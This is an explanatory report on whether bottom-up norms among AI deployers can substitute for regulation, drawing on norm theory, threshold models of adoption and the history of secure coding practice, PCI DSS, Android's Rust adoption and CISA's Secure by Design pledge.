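# Can bottom-up deployer norms substitute for top-down AI regulation?

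## What deployers are, how norms work, and what it would take to replace a law

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and habits that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most public debate about it concerns the companies that train AI models and the governments that might regulate them. Deployers get less attention, though there are many more of them. They are the hospitals, employers, banks, schools, software firms and public agencies that use AI systems, often on people who had no say in it, and they decide for themselves how carefully to do so. Governments can influence those decisions with statutes, inspections and fines, and colleagues, customers and insurers can influence them through what they come to expect of anyone in the trade. The question is how far such expectations can replace statutes.

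### Deployers, developers and five practices

When a hospital buys a triage tool, a program that uses a new patient's symptoms and vital signs to propose how soon a doctor should see them, the company that built the tool is its developer and the hospital is its deployer. The hospital decides which patients the tool sorts, who may overrule it, and what staff do when it goes down. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, makes much the same distinction. It calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. Under this definition, a hospital is the deployer when a nurse drafts discharge notes with a chatbot on its instructions, but a nurse who asks the chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer.

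Yesiltuna (2026) found that "deployer" had appeared in EU law only once before the AI Act, in a non-binding recital of the Payment Services Directive, and that an earlier draft of the Act said "user". "User" does not distinguish the hospital, which sets the policy, from the nurse at the keyboard.

Real cases often involve more parties than the example: one company trains a general-purpose model, a software firm builds the triage tool on top of it, and the hospital uses the tool. The Act calls the software firm a "downstream provider", but this report counts both companies as developers. A hospital that commissions its own tool and puts it into service under its own name also meets the Act's definition of a provider. Similarly, a programmer who builds an AI agent and then runs it for clients is both developer and deployer.

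Five practices recur in what follows, all of them within a deployer's own control.

- Testing before use: the hospital runs the tool on its own past cases before any live patient depends on it, since a tool that did well on the developer's data may do badly on an older or poorer population.
- Telling people they are dealing with AI: the patient learns that a program helped to set their place in the queue.
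- Limiting what an agent may do: an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as sending email or running code, with little supervision) may draft a transfer request but waits for a person to send it.
- Keeping logs: the hospital records what the system received, what it proposed and what staff then did, so that somebody can reconstruct a bad night afterwards.
- Reporting incidents: the hospital tells the developer, a regulator or its peers when something goes wrong.

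The last of these depends heavily on how much counts as "something". In the European Commission text, "serious incident" covers only events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Suppose the tool ranks a heart attack as indigestion and a nurse catches it. Nobody was harmed, so the event falls outside the definition, though other hospitals with the same tool would badly want to know about it. A trade's norm could cover such events even though this definition does not.

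The law already requires some of these practices from some deployers. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists monitoring, human oversight and incident reporting among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Whether deployers would follow these practices without a legal requirement depends on how norms work.

### What makes a habit a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Without both expectations, they no longer prefer to conform. The entry contrasts this with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody does, but not because others do. Similarly, testing triage tools before use is not necessarily a norm, even if most hospitals do it. A habit based on private judgement lasts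 only as long as that judgement, and nobody complains if a newcomer ignores it.

Much of what looks like an emerging norm among deployers may be a practice that, like tooth-brushing, each would follow whatever the others did. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None gave its agents unrestricted autonomy, and many required a person's approval at checkpoints before an agent could continue. But they had also put agents mainly on structured tasks, where staff could check the results and errors were minor or reversible. A sensible manager with no peers would do the same. Organisations willing to discuss their governance with the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries behind the study, are also probably more careful than the rest.

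A survey of businesses suggests that deployer practice is still changing. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August the figure was 56%. Some of that drop may come from who happened to answer. If the drop is real, firms quickly became more cautious, and a settled norm does not usually move nineteen points in a month.

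Norms also need sanctions, meaning any cost that falls on someone who breaks a rule. Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999), define a norm as a social rule that does not rely on the government to announce or enforce it, and they sort its sanctions into six kinds. All six have a counterpart among deployers:

| Sanction | What happens | A deployer's version |
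|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The breach carries its own penalty | An untested tool jams the hospital's own admissions queue |
| Guilt | The violator feels bad about the act | A clinician regrets having switched the tool on |
| Shame | The violator feels lowered in status | The head of IT dreads the next regional meeting |
| Informational | The breach reveals something unwelcome | Missing logs lead an insurer to doubt how the hospital runs its wards |
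| Bilateral, costly | One designated party punishes at its own expense | A business customer cancels a contract it would rather have kept |
| Multilateral, costly | Many parties punish at their own expense | Recruits and partner organisations stay away |

Each kind of sanction has a weakness. Automatic sanctions reflect only the violator's own loss. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of a drunk driver, who risks his own life on the wrong side of the road but gives too little weight to the danger to others. The same problem arises whenever AI harms outsiders, and Recital 13 of the AI Act acknowledges that a system's use may affect people other than its deployer. Costly sanctions depend on people who will punish violators at their own expense, whereas a state can pay its inspectors out of taxes. Informational sanctions don't have this problem, since an insurer that avoids a sloppy hospital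 saves money.

Other people can sanction a breach of a norm only if they know about it. Posner and Rasmusen warn that when many people must learn of a breach before it can be punished, it may not be punished at all. A patient who waited four hours because a program misjudged her may never find out that a program was involved. Disclosure is one of the five practices, and without it outsiders have little chance of enforcing the other four.

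Norms are also hard to start. A norm is a public good: everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped establish it, and no politician or firm can claim much credit for it. Posner and Rasmusen therefore expect too few norms to arise, with qualifications, including that some norms are bad and a shortage of those is no loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, cooperative norms are thought to arise in close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and there is no simple way to change one deliberately, as a legislature can change a law. The IT directors of a region's hospitals may well be such a group, but the many small firms that screen job applicants with AI almost certainly are not.

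One way round these difficulties is to rely on a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker or a card network, whose product others depend on and which can refuse or penalise those who ignore a practice. A gatekeeper can enforce the practice without public outrage. It can check everyone, often automatically, and frequently has commercial reasons to do so. It is debatable whether this still counts as bottom-up, because a browser maker's refusal is a private decision but can feel much like law to a small website.

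Outsiders who cannot see what deployers do may settle for promises, and that encourages symbolic adoption, in which deployers announce or sign up to a practice without doing what it requires. Posner and Rasmusen use a small model of the labour market to show when a signal is informative. Ninety per cent of workers are "steady" and produce x; the rest are "wild" and produce x − y. Employers cannot tell them apart, but they can see who is married. Steady workers enjoy marriage, while wild ones lose z by marrying. If z is greater than y, no wild worker marries to get the higher wage, so marriage is a reliable sign that a worker is steady. The same logic applies to deployers' pledges. A patient learns something from a hospital's pledge only if a careless hospital would lose more by making it than it would gain by passing for a careful one; if hospitals lose nothing by signing and nobody checks,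 they will all sign.

### When a deployer will adopt a practice

These considerations fit into one line. A deployer that weighs costs and benefits will adopt a practice when

b + v·r + p·s ≥ c

Here b is the deployer's private benefit from the practice, such as fewer breakdowns, and c is the cost of the practice. The chance that outsiders observe whether the deployer complies is v, and r is the reputation it would lose if they saw that it didn't. The chance that an authority catches a breach is p, and s is the penalty. With no law in place, p·s is zero, so the norm has to secure compliance without the threat of a legal penalty.

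In an invented example, testing the triage tool costs the hospital 10,000 a year (in any currency) and saves it 4,000 in avoided trouble. Outsiders have a one in ten chance of noticing whether it tests, and 20,000 in reputation depends on what they find, so v·r is 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000. The left side totals 6,000, which is 4,000 less than the cost of testing, so the norm is too weak and the hospital skips the test.

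A law could add a penalty of 50,000. If the regulator catches one breach in fifty (p = 0.02), the expected penalty is 1,000, the total reaches 7,000, and the hospital still skips the test. If the regulator catches one in ten, the expected penalty is 5,000, the total is 11,000, and the hospital tests. The break-even point is p = 0.08. When the large fine is rarely enforced, it adds less incentive than the modest reputational pressure did.

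Measures other than the law could also close the gap. Public test results would do it if they raised v from 0.1 to 0.3, since 0.3 × 20,000 = 6,000. A gatekeeper that checked every hospital and could cost a non-tester 6,000 would also work, as would a free testing kit that cut c to 6,000. The hospital could also turn to symbolic adoption. If publishing a testing policy costs 500 and outsiders cannot tell whether a hospital with a policy actually tests, the hospital can protect its reputation for 500 and keep the other 9,500.

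The inequality leaves out two things, the first of which is the patient. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that testing spares patients 30,000 a year in harm. Society would want the test at a cost of 10,000, but the hospital counts the 30,000 only to the extent that reputation, law or conscience makes it do so. Conscience is part of b, and for many clinicians it may be the largest part.

The inequality also leaves out any effect its terms may have on each other. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities did so more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, as a higher p would predict. They also did so more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.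 The inequality can't explain this second result, because it implies that a threat can only help. Perhaps a threat reduces the willingness included in b, or perhaps regulators mostly threatened facilities that were already reluctant. Either way, adding up the terms gives a rough guide at best.

### How a practice spreads

The hospital in the example decides alone, but real hospitals watch what other hospitals do. Skipping the test does little harm to a hospital's reputation when few others test, but makes it stand out when nearly all of them do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled such choices, in which what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the perceived benefits of acting overtake the perceived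 drawbacks. Granovetter's running example was a riot, but he listed the spread of innovations first among the model's other uses.

A group of 100 hospitals could have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where each threshold is the number of other hospitals that must test before that one does. The hospital with threshold 0 tests regardless, which is enough for the one with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 test. If the hospital with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, only the first hospital would test, because no other would act on a single example, even though the two groups want nearly the same things.

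In general, let r(t) be the share that has adopted by period t, and let F(x) be the share with a threshold of x or lower. (This r is Granovetter's symbol and is unrelated to the reputational stake above.) Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and adoption stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter concluded from this that people's preferences can't be reliably inferred from the outcome. A practice can fail in a trade whose members mostly favour it, as with the lone adopter's 99 neighbours, who look indifferent to safety but are not.

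The compliance condition also gives a deployer's threshold, the number of peers that must test before it does. If the invented hospital's reputational stake grows by 1,000 for every peer that tests, the earlier figure of 20,000 corresponds to 20 peers testing. With no law, the hospital starts testing once 4,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 × n reaches 10,000, where n is the number of peers testing, so its threshold is 60. The feebly enforced law (p = 0.02) lowers the threshold to 50, and the well-enforced one (p = 0.1) lowers it to 10. Even the feebly enforced law, which did not get the hospital to test directly, therefore reduces the number of peers needed by ten. If adoption would otherwise stall because the next deployer needs up to ten more peers, a weak law could lead a whole trade to test, but otherwise it has no visible effect.

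*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) used simulations to test this extreme sensitivity to one person's threshold. In Granovetter's model, a person always acts once the threshold is met and never before. The simulations instead made the probability of acting rise smoothly with the number of adopters, reaching one half at the threshold, and let people drop out again. A little randomness largely removed the sensitivity, because sooner or later someone acts by chance before their threshold is met and adoption keeps spreading. Chance events surely affect hospitals in this way too (a new director arrives, a neighbouring hospital has a scandal), so the one-in-100 result exaggerates how fragile adoption is.

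The start-up problem is harder to solve. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which every member has a threshold of 1, meaning each will act once one other member has. Without randomness, no one ever acts, because no one will go first. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, members are far less willing on average, yet the behaviour still spreads to everyone. Chance, a large buyer, a gatekeeper or a statute can supply a first mover. Macy and Evtushenko also point out that people see only their own contacts, so a hospital that tests may influence other hospitals but go unnoticed by the recruitment agency next door.

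### Replacing a law, working with one, or preparing the way

A norm substitutes for a law when it achieves the same result without the law. In the terms above, b + v·r must reach c for practically every deployer the law would have covered, including those with little conscience and no reputation to protect. A better average is not enough, because if 95 hospitals test and the five worst do not, patients at those five are no safer, and the law would have been mainly for those five. Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

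A norm complements a law when each works better with the other. Compulsory incident reports let peers and customers see who is careless, which raises v. A nurse who is used to having logs may complain when they go missing, which raises p. *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (McAdams, 1997) surveys legal scholarship that found that a legal rule can strengthen or weaken a norm, and that different legal rules can give rise to different norms. The policy choice is therefore often between combinations of law and norm. The same scholarship describes cases where norms nearly replace law, such as ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settle property disputes informally, and diamond traders who prefer to enforce contracts outside the courts. These people are neighbours or repeat business partners, but a patient usually has no such relationship with the owner of a triage tool.

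A voluntary practice can also prepare the way for a law. This is Wildeford's central argument in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, made from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their own associations, and these later formed the basis of formal rules from the US aviation regulator. Trying out a practice shows whether it is workable before anyone makes it compulsory. Wildeford cites the US environmental review law as a warning against skipping that stage. Full reviews under that law have sometimes taken more than four or five years and delayed clean-energy projects that environmentalists wanted.

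A practice can gain legal force without a new statute. To decide whether someone was negligent, courts ask what reasonable care required, and they often look at what others in the field do. Wildeford makes this point about companies that build AI, but it also applies to companies that use it. Once most hospitals test triage tools on their own records, a patient's lawyer can cite that custom against a hospital that did not. The change in common practice has then raised the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects. In the compliance condition, the norm has then started to contribute to p·s.

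People who want to rely on norms permanently usually appeal to speed. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, argued in a 2023 essay that AI moves too fast for strict regulation to keep up, and that best practices and informal negotiation can deal with harms without delaying the benefits. Its examples include companies' terms of service, guidance from the professional engineering association IEEE, and a framework for reducing bias from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The point about speed is sound, though limited. VentureBeat's respondents changed their plans for agents within a month, and no legislature works that fast. The examples are less persuasive. The NIST framework came from a US government agency rather than from the bottom up, and publishing a standard doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. A good standard lowers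 c, because each hospital no longer has to invent its own test, but it doesn't change v or p.

Norms may also develop too slowly. Wildeford notes that aviation had decades to turn habits into rules and that AI may not allow as long. He also worries about companies dropping commitments that become inconvenient, and about competition, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two recruitment agencies use AI to screen applicants. Testing costs an agency 10,000, and each agency that tests improves public trust in the trade enough to earn *both* of them 6,000 (the figures are invented). If both test, each gains 2,000. If only one does, it loses 4,000 and its rival gains 6,000. Each agency is better off skipping the test whatever the other does, so neither tests and both gain nothing. Repeated dealings or a gatekeeper might solve this problem, as would a law that bound both agencies.

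Wildeford's most serious objection is that some failures leave no chance to learn. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a global catastrophe would leave nobody to pass a law. The objection is weaker for deployers than for the companies that build the most powerful models, because a bad triage tool hurts patients at one hospital and other hospitals can learn from it. It is stronger when thousands of deployers rely on the same model, since they may all fail in the same week.

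Developers are far fewer than deployers and easier to regulate, but the best reason to look to deployers is that much of the harm depends on how and where a system is used. A developer can measure how often its triage tool errs on a test set. It cannot know that one emergency department is so short of staff at night that nobody ever overrules the tool. Risks specific to a particular use are therefore best handled by whoever controls that use, while it makes little sense to ask a district hospital to guard against everything a general-purpose model might do. The hospital knows its own wards best but also has the most to lose from finding fault with them, so duties that deployers both define and check for themselves can become self-regulation. Involving patients' groups or independent testers would help, if somebody pays for them.

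Deployers who are willing to act often do not know what to do. A hospital's purchasing team can judge price, compatibility and the vendor's reliability. It is less likely to have a method for working out whether the tool's training data resemble its patients, who decides when the tool and a doctor disagree, or what a misjudged patient can do about it. General management standards for AI exist, but they are meant for every industry, unlike a checklist written for emergency departments. Better guidance might even put pressure on developers, if enough buyers refused any tool without usable logs. If guidance also cut the invented hospital's cost of testing from 10,000 to 6,000, the hospital would test without a law. For a deployer with the same costs but no reputation to lose, the gains from testing would still fall 2,000 short of the cost.

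## Secure coding: how programmers' practices spread

Secure coding means writing programs in ways that stop attackers from misusing them. Programmers have had free guidance on it, and free tools to check their work, for more than twenty years. Many of the habits are well understood and take little effort, so programming is a good test of how far knowledge and peer expectations alone can change practice.

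### One flaw and its fix

Suppose a clerk at a hospital types a surname into a web page to look up a patient. The program behind the page builds a command in SQL, the language most databases use, by pasting the typed text between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'typed text'`

If the clerk types Okafor, the database returns the patients called Okafor. An attacker can use SQL injection to get the whole table by typing `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. It looks for patients whose surname is x or for whom 1 equals 1, and the second condition is true of every patient.

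The standard fix is a parameterized query. The programmer writes `WHERE surname = ?` and sends the typed text to the database separately. The database determines the command's structure before it processes the text, so it can only treat the text as a surname, and the attacker's search returns no records.

A safe database query takes about as long to write as an unsafe one. But a programmer has to write the safe version every time, because one careless query among thousands can expose the database, and somebody has to find the careless queries in old code. The benefit of this work is invisible. In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues call security tools (programs that help find flaws in code) a "preventative innovation", one whose benefit is that something bad doesn't happen, and note that such innovations are especially hard to spread. Their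 example is a flaw in the X Window System, which draws the screen on many Unix and Linux computers. The flaw entered the code in 1991, and a free scanning tool found it in 2014. Several older tools could have found it too, but apparently nobody working on X used them.

### From Microsoft to the card networks

The best-known early push for secure coding came from Microsoft, which was protecting its own business. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through flaws in its software, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff in a memo to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft halted new work on Windows for weeks while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the existing code for flaws. In 2004 it made security work routine through the Security Development Lifecycle, which required product teams to think through likely attacks at the design stage, scan their code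 as they wrote it and pass a security review before release. The practice spread within Microsoft by management order. Microsoft also published the method, which other firms could choose to copy.

In 2003 the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer group with no staff to direct, published a list of the ten most serious kinds of flaw in web applications. It has revised the list every few years since. The OWASP Top 10 is free and short, and it gave teachers, managers and auditors a common checklist. Yet some form of injection, a flaw with a one-line fix, has appeared in every edition. It ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, similarly complain that exploitable vulnerabilities in software generally kept increasing despite standard guidelines and sophisticated tools.

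OWASP's advice gained some force through payment cards. In December 2004 the big card networks issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) for anyone who handles card data. The first version required merchants to write web applications according to secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. A merchant takes on this duty in its contract with the bank that processes its card payments. The networks can fine the bank, which can pass the fine on, and a merchant that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. The card networks are therefore gatekeepers that few shops can do without. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard but plays no part in enforcing it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report*.

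Even with this threat, full compliance has been patchy. Verizon, a US telecoms company that also assesses payment security, has tracked the share of organisations that keep every required control in place all year, not just on the day of the annual assessment. In 2012 that share was just 11.1%, its lowest, and by 2016 it had climbed to a peak of 55.4%, according to Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019). It then slipped to 52.5% in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *Verizon*, and fell to 36.7% in 2018 and just under 28% in 2019, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* blamed the decline on business leaders' lack of long-term strategy and commitment. Compliance improved significantly in 2020, according to Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance*.

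The 2019 figure comes from 334 assessment reports. If those were a random sample, chance alone could move the result by about five points either way, far too little to explain the 27.5-point fall since 2016. But Verizon's mix of clients may have changed.

These percentages also make merchants look more careless than they probably are, because an organisation that misses one control counts the same as one that misses fifty. The 334 reports covered 68,992 controls, or about 207 each. If every control had the same independent chance q of being in place, the share in full compliance would be q²⁰⁷. A share of 0.279 gives q ≈ 0.994, so organisations could have had more than 99% of their controls in place while only 28% had all of them. The same calculation for 2016 gives 0.997. In practice failures cluster in badly run organisations, so the true average was lower, but a merchant outside full compliance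 may still have had most of its controls working. Secure coding is also only a small part of the standard, alongside firewalls, passwords, encryption and much else, so the figures don't measure how many merchants had stopped pasting typed text into their queries.

A gatekeeper's threat appears to lose force between inspections. A merchant that knows when the assessor is coming can fix its security beforehand and neglect it afterwards. A contractual standard does have the advantage of being easy to revise. By Verizon's count, the standard went through 11 updates in 21 years, and organisations had until 31 March 2025 to meet the requirements of version 4.0, which took effect in April 2024.

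### Why some programmers use security tools

Even when a contract binds the merchant, individual programmers still have to do the work. Witschey and colleagues interviewed 42 professional programmers about why they did or did not use security tools, then ran a survey to find out which influences mattered most. They first surveyed programmers at 14 companies, 119 of whom completed the survey. Of the 194 who described their habits, including some who never finished the survey, 130 said they never or almost never used security tools. To find more users, the researchers sent a shorter version to five mailing lists for people who use such tools, offering gift cards for responses. Many of the responses appeared to be automated. The researchers discarded 313 that took under five minutes, which left 61, all but two of them from users.

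Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. The researchers then estimated how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement. Thirty-nine statements predicted tool use, among them these:

| Statement, in brief | Odds of using security tools multiply by |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with these tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
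| They are, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 |
| People who use them here have more prestige | 3.16 |
| I would be embarrassed if my software were insecure | 1.68 |
| My peers review my software thoroughly for security | 1.61 |
| Security is very important for the software I work on | 1.49 |

Programmers who thought security important were somewhat more likely to use security tools, but knowing what colleagues did with the tools was a much better predictor. One more point of agreement with "I have seen what others do" was associated with 4.46 times the odds of using them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a programmer with a 20% chance of using the tools has odds of 0.25. With one more point of agreement, the odds would be about 1.12, or a chance of about 53%. One more point of agreement that security matters for the software would instead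 correspond to a chance of only about 27%.

This only partly fits Bicchieri's account of norms. The expectations that strongly predicted tool use were those of superiors, who can reward or dismiss people, while embarrassment and peer review were among the weaker predictors. The survey is better evidence for imitation and instruction than for shame. In the earlier interviews, every programmer whose employer required security tools used them.

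The researchers' sampling may have inflated the numbers. Of the 123 users in the combined data, 59 came from the mailing lists, whereas 130 of the 132 non-users came from the companies. Any difference between people who join a security tool's mailing list and ordinary employees could therefore look like a cause of tool use, and people on such a list have surely seen others use the tools. The mailing lists can't fully explain the associations, because the researchers chose the 39 statements that correlated with tool use when they looked only at company respondents. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who already uses a scanner has more reason to watch colleagues use theirs.

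Witschey and colleagues also put all 39 statements into a single model, which shows what each adds once the others are accounted for. Seeing others use security tools was still the strongest influence, with a multiplier of 3.69. Superiors' expectations dropped out of the model, but a related statement, that security tools analyse the respondent's software whenever it is built or tested, remained, with a multiplier of 2.67. When an employer sets up such a scan, programmers don't have to remember to run it. For a hospital, the equivalent would be a triage tool that logs its own recommendations by default.

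### Android's move to a safer language

Scanning tools catch flaws after programmers have written them. Google went further with its phone operating system, Android, and changed the language programmers used for new code. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which allow a program to write past the end of its allotted block of memory. An attacker who can trigger such an overflow may be able to take control of the phone. The X Window flaw was of this type. Programmers have long known about the danger, and *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) marks the thirtieth anniversary of a famous hacking guide to exploiting it. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these memory-safety flaws because its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects code that breaks Rust's rules on memory.

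Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to an estimated 36 in 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023, so the drop in share was not just due to an increase in other kinds of flaws.

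Leaving the old code alone worked, even though most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024, because programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in code that stays unchanged. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the density of flaws in code of age t is proportional to e^(−t/λ). With λ = 2.5 years, which is close to Google's experience, five-year-old code has e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 times as many flaws per line as new code, a gap of about 7.4 times. An outside study of flaw lifetimes implies a smaller gap of 3.4 times. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, so a team that writes its new code safely soon has fewer flaws overall without a complete rewrite.

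The 2025 figures suggest that Rust also made programmers faster:

- Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++ in Android's past.
- Google reversed medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++.
- Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions.

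The estimate of 0.2 is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which the team caught before release. One flaw is very little evidence, and there has been less time to find flaws in newer code. Still, even if Rust code had five times as many flaws as Vander Stoep estimates, it would have a thousandth of the historical density. The speed comparison is less reliable. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but Google did not assign languages to tasks at random, and teams may have picked Rust for the tasks that suited it.

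Android is poor evidence for the power of norms. One company controlled the code, employed most of the programmers and chose the language, so it didn't need to persuade competitors or wait for a consensus. The safer practice also turned out to be faster. In the compliance condition, b came to exceed c without help from reputation or law, and a firm in that position will adopt a practice whatever its peers do.

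Vander Stoep suspects that Rust's review times improved greatly between 2023 and 2024 because the team gained expertise, which would mean the benefits were smaller at first. A manager who looked only at the first year's costs might have gone back to C++. Google had the money and patience to continue. In 2024 it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million, and it was also building tools that help Rust work with existing C++ code. This support makes switching cheaper for firms that would never have gone first.

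AI deployers can expect something similar for only some of the five practices. A hospital might keep good logs for its own convenience, because they help it repair its systems, but telling patients that a program helped rank them saves it no time.

### The Secure by Design pledge

The US government tried to spread secure practices across the whole software industry without passing a law. In April 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a campaign called Secure by Design. On 8 May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge to make a good-faith effort within a year towards seven goals:

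- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- reduce the use of default passwords shared across a product;
- reduce one or more entire classes of vulnerability, such as SQL injection;
- get more customers to install security updates;
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit;
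- publish timely and complete public records of vulnerabilities;
- give customers the logs they need to investigate a break-in.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* gave signatories a lot of freedom. To reduce a class of vulnerability, a company could choose the class and which products to start with. CISA suggested enforcing parametrized queries, for instance, and would accept a blog post as evidence of progress. If a company made no measurable progress, CISA merely encouraged it to tell the agency what it had tried. CISA also stated that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

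According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back because they feared regulation by another name. The compromise made the pledge easy to sign for careless and careful companies alike, so a signature was little evidence that a company was careful. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, the security company Fortinet said it had met many of the goals before it signed, and Amazon Web Services described itself as already "well aligned" on the day it signed.

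By November 2024, 248 companies had signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge. Jack Cable, one of the officials in charge, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that perhaps 15 reports were concrete and showed measurable progress. That was about 6% of signatories, though all of them still had at least six months left. CISA could track disclosure policies and vulnerability records from public data, but it lacked complete data on default passwords and classes of vulnerability, so for those it relied on what companies published about themselves.

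Some of the reported progress was substantial. Amazon Web Services began to require multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts in July 2024, and nearly 700,000 of its customers had enrolled for the first time since April. Microsoft started requiring it for several cloud services in October. Nobody can say how much of this the pledge caused, because Amazon's count began before the pledge existed and Microsoft was already under heavy criticism for security failures. The monthly meetings where signatories' engineers described their work to one another, with around 150 people attending, were a better sign that a norm was forming. These meetings may have done more good than the signatures, given what Witschey and colleagues found about seeing others use security tools.

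Cable did not plan to remove companies that failed to deliver. Instead, CISA would publish a page of links to progress reports, and readers could see which companies were missing. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists ten companies. Four have no report title under their names, and one of the two items under the data-security firm Rubrik is only its announcement that it had adopted the pledge.

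Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports some 300 signatories by April 2025, of which about 3% appear on the page. Other companies may have published reports that CISA never linked to. But being missing from the list does little harm to a company's reputation when nearly every other signatory is missing too.

CISA had also hoped an independent civil-society group would judge the companies' progress. Before the first year was up, the programme lost its leaders. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025 amid the Trump administration's staff cuts. A month earlier, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the pledge. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach to Secure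 by Design would "evolve". *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published the plan in October 2026.

On 9 November 2026 Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presents it as an attempt to extend their work on the pledge. They plan to measure the state of software security, change software makers' incentives and raise the public's expectations, and they are asking for donations. The pledge's biggest gap was measurement. The episode also shows how much a voluntary scheme can depend on a few people and a supportive administration. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead makes secure design a legal duty.

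### Code written by AI

AI systems now write code that programmers used to write themselves, and early tests found that this code was often insecure. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, 89 programming scenarios in which a well-known flaw was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, tested more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the samples. The models avoided SQL injection about 80% of the time, but avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser, only about 14% of the time.

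Both tests used models well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. The gap between the two flaws may partly reflect the published code that models learn from. Parametrized queries are common in that code, so models may have picked up programmers' good habits along with their bad ones. It is also easier to see that a query is unsafe than to work out whether text on a web page came from a stranger.

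AI is also exposing defects that programmers left unfixed. Zabierek and Lord write that these defects have sat in shipping products for years and belong to the same classes that topped lists of defects two decades ago. The industry's guidance is changing in response. SAFECode, a software-industry group, had published a secure-design guide with only general remarks about AI. Its *What About the Role of AI* explains that AI's role in detecting and fixing flaws had changed a great deal in nine months.

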